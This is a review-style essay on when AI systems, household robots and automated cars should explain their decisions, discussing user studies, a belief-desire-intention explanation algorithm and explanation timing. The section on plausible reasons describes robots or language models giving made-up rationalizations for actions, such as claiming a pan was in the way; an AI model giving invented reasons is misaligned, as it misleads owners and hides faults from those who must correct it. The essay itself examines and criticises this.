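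Deters and colleagues therefore looked for behavior that could reveal a need for explanation. They asked 66 people what they had done when software confused them, and compiled 17 signs, such as moving back and forth between pages. Timing matters for some of them, since one wrong password is probably a typing error but several in a row suggest that the user needs help. The signs come from people's memories, so the next step would be to check how often they appear when a user doesn't need an explanation.

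### A test for one feature

The evidence suggests a rule of thumb for deciding whether a feature needs an explanation, based on four factors: the seriousness of an error, the user's ability to act on the answer, familiarity and surprise. The table applies these factors to an invented email app that moves suspicious messages to a junk folder.

| | Newsletter from a shop | Message from the user's doctor |
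|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | A missed discount | A missed appointment |
| Ability to act | The user could restore it but has little reason to | The user can restore it and mark the sender as safe |
| Familiarity | The filter does this every week | The filter has never done this before |
| Surprise | None | High, because the user has written to this address |
| Result | No explanation | One sentence and a button |

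For the doctor's message, the sentence might be "This message contains a link that resembles a known scam." The button would return the message to the inbox and mark the sender as trusted.

The severity of a possible error should count most, since a serious error can justify an explanation even when the other factors do not. The survey by Weber and colleagues is weak evidence for this. Respondents wanted explanations more for self-driving cars and predictive policing than for systems already in use, but those two applications are both riskier and less familiar, so the survey can't show which difference mattered.

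*How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues, 2027) gives more direct evidence on familiarity. Thirteen employees of one company read step-by-step descriptions of two programs and noted anything they wanted explained. They noted 105 needs for a program the company had just introduced and 48 for Microsoft Teams, which they used every day. The Teams descriptions were slightly longer, at 76 steps against 67, so the difference per step was even larger. However, the new program was for designing electrical grids and would probably have raised more questions in any case. An app can stop showing explanations automatically to users who are familiar with it, but it should still let them ask for one, because they can be wrong about how it works.

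Surprise is mainly useful for deciding when to show an explanation. *Questioning the AI* (2020), based on interviews about the design of AI products, concludes that explanations are critical when a result is unexpected or unfamiliar, or when the user disagrees with it. But in *User needs for explanations of recommendations* (2023), users of recommender systems tended to look at explanations when they disliked the recommended items only in some product categories, and the tendency was the opposite in categories where the choice mattered less to them. The study did not find enough statistical evidence that the need for explanations depends on the type of product.

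Suppose the email filter moves 100 messages a week to the junk folder, two of them by mistake, and each reason takes three seconds to read. Reading a reason for every message would take five minutes a week. If the app gave reasons only for messages from people the user had written to, there might be four, including one for the doctor's message that was filtered by mistake, and reading them would take 12 seconds. The other mistake could be a job offer from an unknown company, which would get no reason. A "Why is this here?" link would help a user who found the offer in the junk folder, but a user who never opened the folder wouldn't know to ask.

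### Explanations that nobody asks for

People can be treated unfairly by an app without noticing. A jobs app might show a well-paid vacancy to 40 of every 1,000 qualified men but only 20 of every 1,000 equally qualified women. A woman who isn't shown the vacancy doesn't know she missed it, so she has no reason to ask for an explanation, and an app that explains only surprising results wouldn't give her one.

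People may also prefer not to discover unfairness. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and chose which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI system had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

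Participants who would earn more if the loan was repaid were especially keen to see the ratings and especially likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness checks, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, so a general dislike of reading can't explain it. Participants seem to have avoided learning something that might make it harder to choose the more profitable borrower. When explanations revealed that the AI had penalized women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to overrule it.

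This supports the idea that expected feelings can keep people from reading an explanation. People can also undervalue explanations when their feelings are not involved. In a second experiment, an AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then found out for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, the rating was probably too harsh. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenters led them through this reasoning.

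Low demand therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is unnecessary. Nor does it mean that every user should get one, because the person who needs it may be someone else. A loan officer can change the decision, so a lender could make reading the explanation part of the procedure instead of an optional click. A borrower who is refused, as CK was, needs an explanation to contest the decision.

Neither of them can see a pattern across thousands of cases, and an individual explanation could even hide it. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) reports a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments. It found that people considered an explanation of an algorithm's purpose fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. The jobs app could tell every user "We show vacancies that match your profile", and both the men and the women might be satisfied.

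An auditor or regulator can find the problem more easily, because no single user can observe the difference between 40 and 20 in 1,000. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about machines that sort mail by postal code. The public may not care how they work, but engineers still need explanations to find errors and security risks. If an auditor finds that the jobs app treats women differently, the company can tell the women who were affected. They would then have evidence to support a complaint and a reason to ask about their own cases.

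## A household robot: explaining only what surprises

People can see when a household robot does something odd, whereas a jobs app can hide a vacancy without anyone noticing. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a person in a kitchen telling a robot to put some used cups in the dishwasher. The table with the cups on it is nearer, but the robot drives to the dishwasher first and opens it. It may still finish the job, but the person watching can't tell whether it has misunderstood the order.

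A robot that explained every movement would soon annoy people. Wang and colleagues therefore surveyed people about which actions they want explained and what the explanations should say, then wrote two algorithms based on the answers.

### The kitchen survey

The 33 volunteers were students, doctoral researchers and faculty members. They saw a still picture of a kitchen with a robot and read about several household tasks. In each task, the robot did something likely to seem odd. For each scene, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six possible explanations were. This produced 120 responses.

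Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. For a surprise rating s, the fitted formula is

odds = 0.22 × 3.30ˢ.

A rating of 1, "not at all surprised", gives odds of 0.73, or a 42% chance of wanting an explanation. The chance rises to 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at 3. Surprise clearly matters, but about four in ten unsurprised people would still have said yes to an explanation. That may be the "why-not mentality" that Deters and colleagues describe, since saying yes in a survey has no downside.

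The ratings of the six explanations differed widely. The examples in the table are invented to fit the dishwasher scene.

| What the explanation names | Example | Average usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "I am going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | "I am clearing away the cups." | 1.59 |
| The key contextual factor | "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it." | 4.38 |
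| The key factor and a redundant action | "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it. Then I will go to the table." | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | "The cups are on the table, the dishwasher is closed, and I can't open it while holding cups." | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | "I am going to open the dishwasher, go to the table, pick up the cups and load them." | 3.34 |

Naming the action or the goal is almost useless because the user can see where the robot is going and gave the order. The user didn't know that the door was closed. Adding more information lowered the ratings, but by much less, and Wang and colleagues report no significance test for these differences.

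The sample was small and academic, and 70% of participants were aged 25 to 34. Participants only imagined the scenes, so they had time to read each explanation and no chores to do. The statistical analysis treats the 120 responses as independent, although each person gave several, so the true range of uncertainty is probably wider than the published one.

### When to explain and what to mention

Wang and colleagues designed their algorithms for robots with a belief-desire-intention architecture. A "belief" is a stored statement about the world, such as "the dishwasher door is closed". The robot also has goals and a library of plans that programmers wrote. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When the trigger occurs and the robot's beliefs satisfy the condition, the robot adopts the plan as an intention. A step can be an action or a smaller plan. For example, the plan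 for storing a used cup contains a plan for opening the dishwasher if needed.

This makes faithful explanations much easier to produce, because the robot chose its plan by checking the same statements it can quote to the user.

To decide when to explain, the robot keeps a set N(a) for every action a, containing the actions the user would expect to follow it. When the robot adopts a plan with the steps a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, it checks each pair of consecutive steps. If aᵢ₊₁ is not in N(aᵢ), the robot marks aᵢ₊₁ for explanation and adds it to N(aᵢ), so it will not explain the same pair again.

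If the list starts empty, the robot explains every sequence once. Designers can avoid this by entering familiar pairs of actions in advance, such as opening a door and then going through it. The robot can also keep a separate list for each user, because the person who told it to clean the kitchen expects it to drive there, but a housemate who didn't hear the order may not.

The other algorithm chooses what to mention. It collects the conditions of the current plan and of all the larger plans that contain it into a set Γ. It then goes through the remaining steps, starting from the surprising action, until one changes something in Γ. The explanation consists of Γ and the actions up to that step.

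With a few invented details filled in, the dishwasher example runs like this:

1. The user gives the order. The only action on the list after this order is driving to the table, but the robot's next action is driving to the dishwasher. It marks this action for explanation and adds it to the list.
2. Opening the door after driving to the dishwasher is already on the list, so it needs no explanation of its own.
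3. The robot collects two conditions: "there is a used cup on the table" from the plan for storing cups, and "the dishwasher door is closed" from the plan for opening the dishwasher.
4. Driving to the dishwasher changes neither condition. Opening the door changes the one about the door, so the search stops there.
5. Before driving off, the robot can tell the user, "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it."

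The published algorithm needs repairs to produce this result. It compares only actions within the same plan, so it never checks a plan's first action. The example therefore has to treat the order as the step before that action. The formula for Γ also leaves out the current plan's conditions, although the accompanying text includes them. Without them, the explanation would leave out the closed door. The algorithm also returns every condition in Γ, which could be a long list if many plans are nested. Keeping only the condition that the last action changes would give the short answer that people preferred.

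Even the short answer may leave the user wondering why the robot didn't fetch the cups before opening the dishwasher. The robot can't open the door while holding them. One of the longer explanations in the survey included this fact, but the algorithm searches only the conditions of plans, so it would miss the fact if the programmers had stored it as a requirement of the door-opening action.

The method of learning is crude too. After explaining a pair of actions once, the robot adds it to the list permanently, whether or not the user heard the explanation. Suppose that a week later the dishwasher is already open, but a faulty sensor reports it as closed. The robot drives there again and gives no explanation because the pair is on the list. If it had repeated "The dishwasher is closed", the user would have discovered the fault.

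Wang and colleagues demonstrated the algorithms in a simulated household but have not yet tried them on a physical robot or tested the explanations with users.

### Failures and other departures from the routine

Every scene in the kitchen survey contained an odd action, so the survey can't show whether people want explanations of routine ones. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), a preregistered study, included both. Its 186 participants watched 16 videos of robots and indicated whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The list of videos in Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues' *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024) covers seven kinds of situation:

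- normal success;
- an error, such as a failed grasp;
- an inability, such as a broken wrist;
- uncertainty about a location or path;
- a poor choice of grasp or path;
- a breach of social norms, for example about distance;
- unforeseen circumstances.

The need for an explanation differed significantly between situations. Explaining why the robot acted as it did was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot simply did its job. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations. These results fit the idea that a robot should stay silent during routine work. But most of the non-routine situations involved a problem as well as a surprise, so the study doesn't show which of the two makes people want an explanation.

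In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) showed 372 people a video in which someone asks a robot for a cup and doesn't get it. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the participants didn't know this. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved an arm towards it. Each version was made both with and without the robot shaking its head.

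Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions. The robot's gestures didn't replace an explanation, because people took the head shake for disobedience and didn't understand the purpose of the arm movement. Asked why they wanted an explanation, 26.3% wrote that the robot had not met their expectations. Another 22% wanted to know whether it could and would do the task correctly, 11.6% wanted to fix the robot or have someone else fix it, and 5.6% wanted to correct their own behavior. "The cup is too far away" would serve most of these purposes, because the listener could then move the cup.

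A list of expected actions is only a guess about what surprises the user, and a robot could also look for signs of surprise. In *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures*, Kontogiorgos (2023) objects to explanations that consist of statistical properties and ignore the user's situation, because the system has no information about whether anyone needs one. In one example, a user who can't follow what a robot is doing smiles and looks at it instead of asking a question. A robot that detected such reactions could explain itself without waiting for a "why?" It might also have caught the faulty dishwasher sensor, which the list misses. But it would have to watch people in their homes, and a smile can mean many things. Kontogiorgos also suggests that robots could explain failures through movement, though Han and Yanco's results are a reason to add words.

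### Before or after a failure

A robot that can foresee a failure can explain it before it happens. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this with videos of a robot that puts screws into a tray for gearbox kits. During the task, the screw bin was empty, an experimenter moved the bin, or the tray was out of reach. Each of the 186 participants, who were not the same people as in the preregistered study, saw three versions of the robot.

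One version of the robot reported only that it had failed, and another also named the step that had gone wrong. The third constantly checked the assumptions behind its task, such as whether the bin contained screws. When an assumption was false, it announced the problem before attempting the action that would have failed.

| | Failure only | Failed step, afterwards | Cause, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
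| Example | "I could not complete my task." | "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." | "The bin is empty, so I will not be able to pick a screw." (invented) |
| Identified the empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the distant tray | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Trust (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (1–7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
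| Preferred by | 7 people | 49 people | 127 people |

The early explanation did best on every measure, but it also gave the cause, while the later one named only the failed step. This difference in content may partly explain even the timing ratings, because people rated the more informative of the two late versions as better timed, although both came at the same point. Isolating the effect of timing would require comparing the same sentence given before and after the failure.

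An early explanation lets someone refill the bin before the robot wastes time on it. One participant, though, thought it sensible for a robot to look for its own solution before reporting a problem.

The best level of detail may depend on the moment. Nair, Rossi and Rossi recruited 85 people for *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, in which a robot folded and moved clothes. Short explanations in real time made it most transparent, followed by detailed explanations when its plan changed. Users are also most likely to be surprised when the plan changes.

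### Reasons and counterfactuals in an entrance hall

Most of these studies used pictures or videos, but Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, left a robot in the entrance hall of a university building for four days, where it tried to start conversations with passers-by. For each person it detected, the robot multiplied its confidence in the detection by a score for engagement, based on distance and gaze. It greeted the person with the highest result if that result passed a threshold, and otherwise greeted nobody in particular.

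People who walked up to the robot saw a photo of the scene on its screen, with a description of its latest decision. One group saw only the description, for example, that the robot had tried to get person A to talk to it. A second group also saw the reason, for example, that A was looking at the robot. A third group saw the reason and a counterfactual, for example, that the robot would have chosen person B if A had looked away. Everyone was then asked to predict what the robot would do if someone called Bob were also there. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0.

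| Group | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 30 | 0.06 |
| Description and reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| Description, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

Love and colleagues report that the reason significantly improved people's predictions and that adding the counterfactual canceled the gain. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because individual scores varied widely (standard deviation about 0.9) and a simple comparison of these averages would not reach significance with groups of this size.

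Love and colleagues suspect that the counterfactual was too much to take in, or that it gave people the false impression that the robot would have liked to talk to someone else. They didn't measure mental effort, so the first explanation is a guess, though a reasonable one for people on their way through a hall. An applicant refused credit has more time and more reason to study a counterfactual.

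### A robot with no beliefs to quote

The kitchen robot can give its reason because programmers wrote its conditions and plans in readable form. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Such a network may open the dishwasher first without containing any statement that the door is closed or any rule for handling a closed door.

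The list of expected actions could still work for such a robot if another program recognized and named the robot's actions. The search for a reason would fail because there would be no conditions to search. A language model could easily write "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it", but Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a language model may make up its answers if it has no access to the robot's real abilities, decisions and actions. They recommend that developers decide in advance what the robot must record. A log can record that the robot opened the door at 6:40 and picked up the first cup at 6:42, but it can include the reasons only if the robot's software represents them in some form.

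Many of the questions people ask about household robots can be answered without giving a reason. Wachowiak and colleagues collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched videos or read reports of robots doing housework, including demonstrations by Google, Figure and Physical Intelligence. More than a fifth of the questions were about details of the task, such as which ingredients the robot had put in a salad. Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions. Questions about potential problems, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", had the highest average rating, at 4.01 out of 5. Questions beginning with "why" ranked second to last of 12 categories, at 3.58.

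This result is consistent with the preregistered study, in which people rated why-explanations highly. Participants in that study were responding to particular incidents, most of them problems, while participants here were thinking about what they would ask a robot at work. But the result shows a limit of using surprise to trigger explanations, because people want to know what a robot would do with a dropped shirt before it drops one. If the robot uses a learned network, developers could answer by dropping shirts and recording what happens, without finding out how the network works.

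When people do expect a robot to give a reason, they usually expect one that treats the robot as having a mind. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots and asked what explanations they would expect it to give for various chores. The share of explanations implying that the robot perceived, wanted or knew something, as in "The fridge was empty", ranged from 64% for the most machine-like robot to 74% for the most human-like. So if a language model made up an account of what the robot saw and wanted, it would sound normal even if something else had caused the movement.

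*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) offers a partial solution for robots that learn their objectives from people. The robot watches someone carry a coffee cup across a table several times and works out how much each feature of the movement matters, such as the cup's tilt or its distance from a laptop. Suppose the person always keeps the cup within two degrees of upright but carries it past the laptop at distances of 10, 30 and 60 centimeters (the numbers are invented). The steady tilt suggests the person was paying attention to it. The varying distance could mean that the laptop doesn't matter, or that the person forgot about it while concentrating on the cup.

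The robot judges whether a feature varies unusually widely by comparing the variation with simulations in which the feature did or didn't matter. It then tells the user, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. In a test with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a message than after no guidance or watching the robot move.

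The user receives one sentence to act on and never sees the statistics behind it. The robot's uncertainty triggers the message, so the message can arrive before the robot does anything surprising. However, the method depends on named features, such as "distance to the laptop", and a network that turns images directly into movements doesn't come with a list of them.

### Whether a plausible reason is enough

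If nobody can extract the real reason for a robot's action from its network, the robot could still give a reason that merely fits what it did. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) call this a post-hoc rationalization, in contrast to an introspective explanation, which comes from the process that produced the decision.

They consider a rationalization sufficient when a service robot has surprised someone. The explanation is meant to make the user comfortable with the robot and better at using it, so a reason the user will understand or accept may be better than the true one, as long as it fits the robot's behavior in the situations the user is likely to see. People also explain themselves this way, since much of their decision-making isn't conscious.

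*Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) reports an experiment with 292 people on how the plausibility of an explanation relates to trust. In a written scenario, a person or a robot offered a stranger a cookie, and in some versions also offered two dollars for eating it. The explanation was always that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. Participants rated the plausibility of this story at 5.45 out of 7 when the person told it and 2.75 when the robot did. Those who found it more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the speaker more and were more willing to eat the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues didn't vary plausibility directly, so trusting people may have found the story easier to believe.

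The finding supports Sheh and Monteath's view that a plausible reason can put people at ease. It is also a warning, because the story about eating with friends was false, and the participants who believed it trusted the robot more.

Sheh and Monteath themselves reject using rationalizations to correct faults, predict the behavior of critical systems or hold someone accountable. A rationalization may fit every case seen so far and fail in the next one, and the user may be unable to tell which kind of explanation the robot has given. Their newest references date from 2018, before language models made it easy to produce a fluent reason for almost anything.

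Their position is hard to apply here because questions about a household robot can fall on either side of this distinction. A user who asks why it went to the dishwasher may just be curious or may want to check whether it understood the order. Suppose the robot goes there first because the people who trained it always did. The explanation "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going to open it" fits when the door is closed, but the robot would go there even if the door were open, so the user learns a false rule. This hardly matters when the robot is handling cups. But if it knocks a pan off the stove because it failed to recognize the handle, and explains that the pan was in the way, the owner will move the pan and leave the fault uncorrected.

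False reasons can also make people doubt true ones. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that people hold beliefs such as "robots do not lie", which change as people interact with robots. A family that has caught its robot inventing reasons may ignore it when it correctly warns that the stove is on.

Developers can at least check whether a reason fits the robot's behavior, as Sheh and Monteath require. They could give the same order many times, with the dishwasher open in half of the trials. If the robot goes to the dishwasher first every time, the closed door is not the reason. If it goes straight to the table whenever the door is open, its behavior does depend on the door, even if nobody knows how the network represents it. Without such a test, the robot could say "The dishwasher has to be open before I can load the cups", which is true whether or not the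 closed door caused the movement. After an accident with a hot pan, that kind of answer would not be enough, and the owner would need the robot's records and someone able to read them.

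## An automated car: what to tell passengers, and when

A passenger in an automated car may have only a few seconds to ask why it did something odd, while the owner of a household robot usually has time. Suppose the car is traveling at 30 miles (48 km) per hour when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The passenger, who is reading a message on a phone, feels the car brake and looks up.

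One explanation is a heat map over the camera image, showing how strongly each part influenced the braking. In an invented example, the pedestrian's legs are red, for the strongest influence, the edge of the van is orange and the painted crossing is yellow. If the crossing were redder than the person, a developer would suspect that the car might not brake for people who cross elsewhere. The passenger would have to find the screen, match the colors to the street and guess what they mean. A spoken message, "Braking for a pedestrian", takes about two seconds to hear and tells the passenger what they missed.

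Even a two-second explanation can be too long to finish before the car has to act. At 30 miles per hour, the car covers 27 meters in that time, so if a pedestrian steps out 25 meters ahead, it has to start braking before the sentence ends. When the car slows for a traffic jam a kilometer away, it can explain well in advance.

The driver behind an automated car has much the same problem as the passenger, because the car may block the view. Waymo's driverless robotaxis have a display on top that signals to pedestrians that the car is yielding and to drivers behind that someone is crossing (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*).

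### Rating the need for an explanation

Yuan Shen and colleagues at the University of Illinois studied which moments of a drive need an explanation in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, a 2020 paper with the same title as the later study of Facebook users. They started with 1,232 dashboard-camera clips of human drivers braking, most about ten seconds long. They removed clips that were poor quality or showed the driver breaking traffic rules or taking serious risks, which left 1,103.

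Five students aged 18 to 25, all with US driving licenses, rated every clip. They imagined being passengers and pressed a button when they thought an explanation was needed. They also scored the need for it from 0 to 1 and wrote what the car should tell them. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores for each clip and averaged the other three.

The findings about types of scene and passenger come from a separate survey, in which 18 people watched 38 typical clips and rated the need for an explanation from 1 to 10. The clips' average ratings ranged from 2.27 to 8.22. The table shows how closely the ratings were related to what happened in each clip.

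| Scene | Correlation with the rated need |
|---|---|
| Near crash | 0.18 |
| Merging or changing lanes | 0.12 |
| Slowing down | 0.11 |
| Parking | 0.10 |
| Pedestrians | 0.02 |
| Stop sign | 0.01 |

All of these correlations are weak. Whether a clip showed a near crash accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings. People also disagreed about the same clip, with an average standard deviation of 2.97 points. They agreed most about a car that braked suddenly (2.11) and least about one that gradually sped up (3.41).

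People in the survey were watching the road and could usually see who was crossing, so the figure for pedestrians doesn't show that the passenger with the phone needs no explanation. Shen and colleagues suspect that the need for an explanation depends on how far an event departs from what the passenger expects, as with the kitchen robot. If they are right, a car slowing down at a stop sign needs little explanation, because everyone expects it.

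The researchers classed participants as aggressive drivers if they described themselves that way, often changed lanes unnecessarily or usually drove faster than 35 miles per hour where the limit was 30. These participants rated the need for an explanation 18% lower than cautious drivers did. The survey had only 18 people, so a few individuals could have produced this difference. People who had paid more attention to a clip rated the need slightly higher (a correlation of 0.19), perhaps because dramatic clips held their attention and left them with questions.

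Shen and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict whether a passenger would need an explanation, using four seconds of video and the car's acceleration. The network estimates where a human driver would look and analyzes those parts of the picture. Its score is how often it ranks a moment that needs an explanation above one that doesn't, so guessing should score about 0.5. The network scored 0.63 when a rating above 0.5 counted as a need, and 0.68 when the cutoff was 0.7. Random guesses on the same test clips scored 0.58 and 0.54, so the gain was modest. Even with a score of 0.68, the network would put about a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

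A road-facing camera also can't show whether the passenger has seen the pedestrian. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that physiological data and proprioceptive data (about position and motion) were key to predicting when passengers wanted explanations. A car that used such data would have to monitor its passengers' bodies to time its explanations.

### Before or after the car acts

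An automated car can explain its actions before or after it takes them. Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations and Expectations*, reported early results from eight people, but no result was statistically significant. The full experiment, reported in Du, Haspiel and colleagues' *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), had 32 participants. Each sat in a real Nissan surrounded by screens and took four simulated rides of six to eight minutes, in which the car did all the driving. Each ride included three unexpected events, such as a sudden change of route.

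On one ride, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained each action seven seconds in advance ("Rerouting, traffic reported ahead."). On a third, it explained each action within a second after acting ("Rerouted. Identified road obstruction."). On a fourth, it explained in advance and asked for permission ("Unclear lane lines, reroute?").

People rated their trust in the car significantly higher when it explained in advance without asking permission than on any of the other three rides. Du and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in general when they compared the average trust rating for advance and late explanations with the rating for no explanation. The timing of explanations did not significantly affect anxiety or mental effort. When participants ranked the four rides by trust, they placed the car that asked permission about as high as the one that explained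 in advance, but they rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent.

Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan School of Information that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much". That is a fair summary of their effect on trust, but they can have other benefits. In an experiment by Körber and others, cited by Du and colleagues, the car explained why it had asked the driver to take over. The explanation did not significantly increase trust, but people felt they understood the system and its reasons better.

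Each ride had different events, which weakens the comparison between early and late explanations. The late explanations covered a truck that stopped abruptly, while the early ones covered an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. The truck may have been more alarming, which could have lowered trust regardless of when the explanation came. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 94 meters in seven seconds, so the result applies to events the car can foresee, not to a pedestrian who suddenly steps out.

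People who do part of the driving also need explanations that help them drive. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a simulator where the students steered and the car braked by itself for obstacles. Shortly before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

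Drivers who heard only that the car was braking drove over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suspect that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. Drivers who heard a reason also accepted the system more.

Every message came before the braking, so the experiment compares what the car tells the driver, not when. Going over the edge of the road was the only one of six driving measures that differed significantly between groups. Koo and colleagues report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, but if higher scores mean better feelings, as the paper states, the published scores contradict this.

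Manhua Wang found a similar conflict between comfort and safety in a simulator study of 39 drivers, part of the dissertation *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*. The drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their reactions to hazards. The car can give a longer explanation to a passenger who never has to take the wheel.

### Speaking, waiting or staying silent

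Passengers seem to prefer explanations in critical and risky situations to a continuous stream of them. Atakishiyev and colleagues report this preference from *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023), which tested explanations on real roads.

In *When2Talk* (2026), Hamid, Li and Liang compared a car that announced every event immediately with a selective one that could also wait or stay silent. The 41 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in the passenger seat of a simulated car that drove itself. In some scenes they watched the road, and in others they used a phone, either for a counting task with regular breaks or to watch a continuous video. The researchers had decided in advance what the selective car would do at each event.

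In the table, the number before each slash is the average rating for the car that always spoke, and the number after it is for the selective car. All ratings are from 1 to 7.

| Event | Passenger | Selective car | Interruption | Usefulness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 | 4.66 / 4.46 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 | 4.37 / 4.61 |
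| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 | 6.05 / 6.07 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Spoke 20 seconds later | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 | 4.17 / 5.20 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Phone video | Spoke 20 seconds later | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 | 4.05 / 5.00 |
| Slight slowdown | Phone video | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 | 3.68 / 5.20 |

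Delaying non-urgent messages worked well. People felt less interrupted, found the delay more appropriate and did not rate the message as significantly less useful. Giving no message also reduced interruption, but it lowered usefulness ratings. Both cars gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same time, yet their interruption ratings differed by 0.56 points, so factors other than the message and its timing can affect ratings. The differences for the remaining events were much larger, between 1.5 and 2.3 points.

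People did not clearly prefer either car for the pedestrian event. A passenger watching the road doesn't need to hear that someone is crossing, but may want to know whether the car has detected them. One participant wanted to hear about events such as the emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". This confirmation is most useful before the car starts to brake, since braking is itself a sign that the car has detected something.

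The more people already trusted automated cars, the more they favored the selective one. In the scenes where it stayed silent, prior trust correlated at 0.78 with how much more appropriate people found its behavior. A nervous first-time rider might therefore want more messages than a regular rider, and a setting could let riders choose.

The participants were all between 19 and 30, and most had never ridden in an automated car. Hamid and colleagues tested the pedestrian scenario only with passengers who were watching the road. The closest evidence for the passenger with the phone comes from the emergency vehicle scenario, in which participants were using their phones. They rated an immediate message about the vehicle as highly appropriate and useful.

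### Detailed explanations that reveal errors

The next decision is how much detail to give. "Stopping for a pedestrian" tells the passenger more than "Stopping for a road user", but it will be wrong if the car has mistaken a cyclist for a pedestrian. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested how passengers react when detailed explanations expose such errors.

The 39 participants took three virtual-reality rides in a simulated town. On one ride, the explanations used vague terms: "traffic sign" for every traffic light, "road user" for every pedestrian, and "vehicle" for everything else that moved. On the other two, the explanations were detailed, but the researchers inserted errors into 1 of 22 (about 5%) on one ride and 12 of 24 (50%) on the other. None of the errors affected the driving. The car stopped and turned correctly even when it described a green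 light as switched off.

After each ride, participants rated how safe and how anxious they had felt and whether they had wanted to take over. They couldn't take over, but they could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | Detailed, 5% wrong | Detailed, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
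| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt significantly less safe when half of the detailed explanations were wrong than when 5% were. They were also more anxious on that ride than on either of the others, and 25 of the 39 called its explanations implausible in their comments. A single error among 22 explanations did little harm, and several people wrote that the explanations on that ride matched what they saw.

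Perceived safety on the vague ride did not differ significantly from that on either of the other rides, so the tests don't support the link the paper's summary draws between vague explanations and feeling less safe. The gap in button presses between the vague ride and the more accurate detailed ride is also partly due to length, because the vague ride lasted 330 seconds and the other 256.

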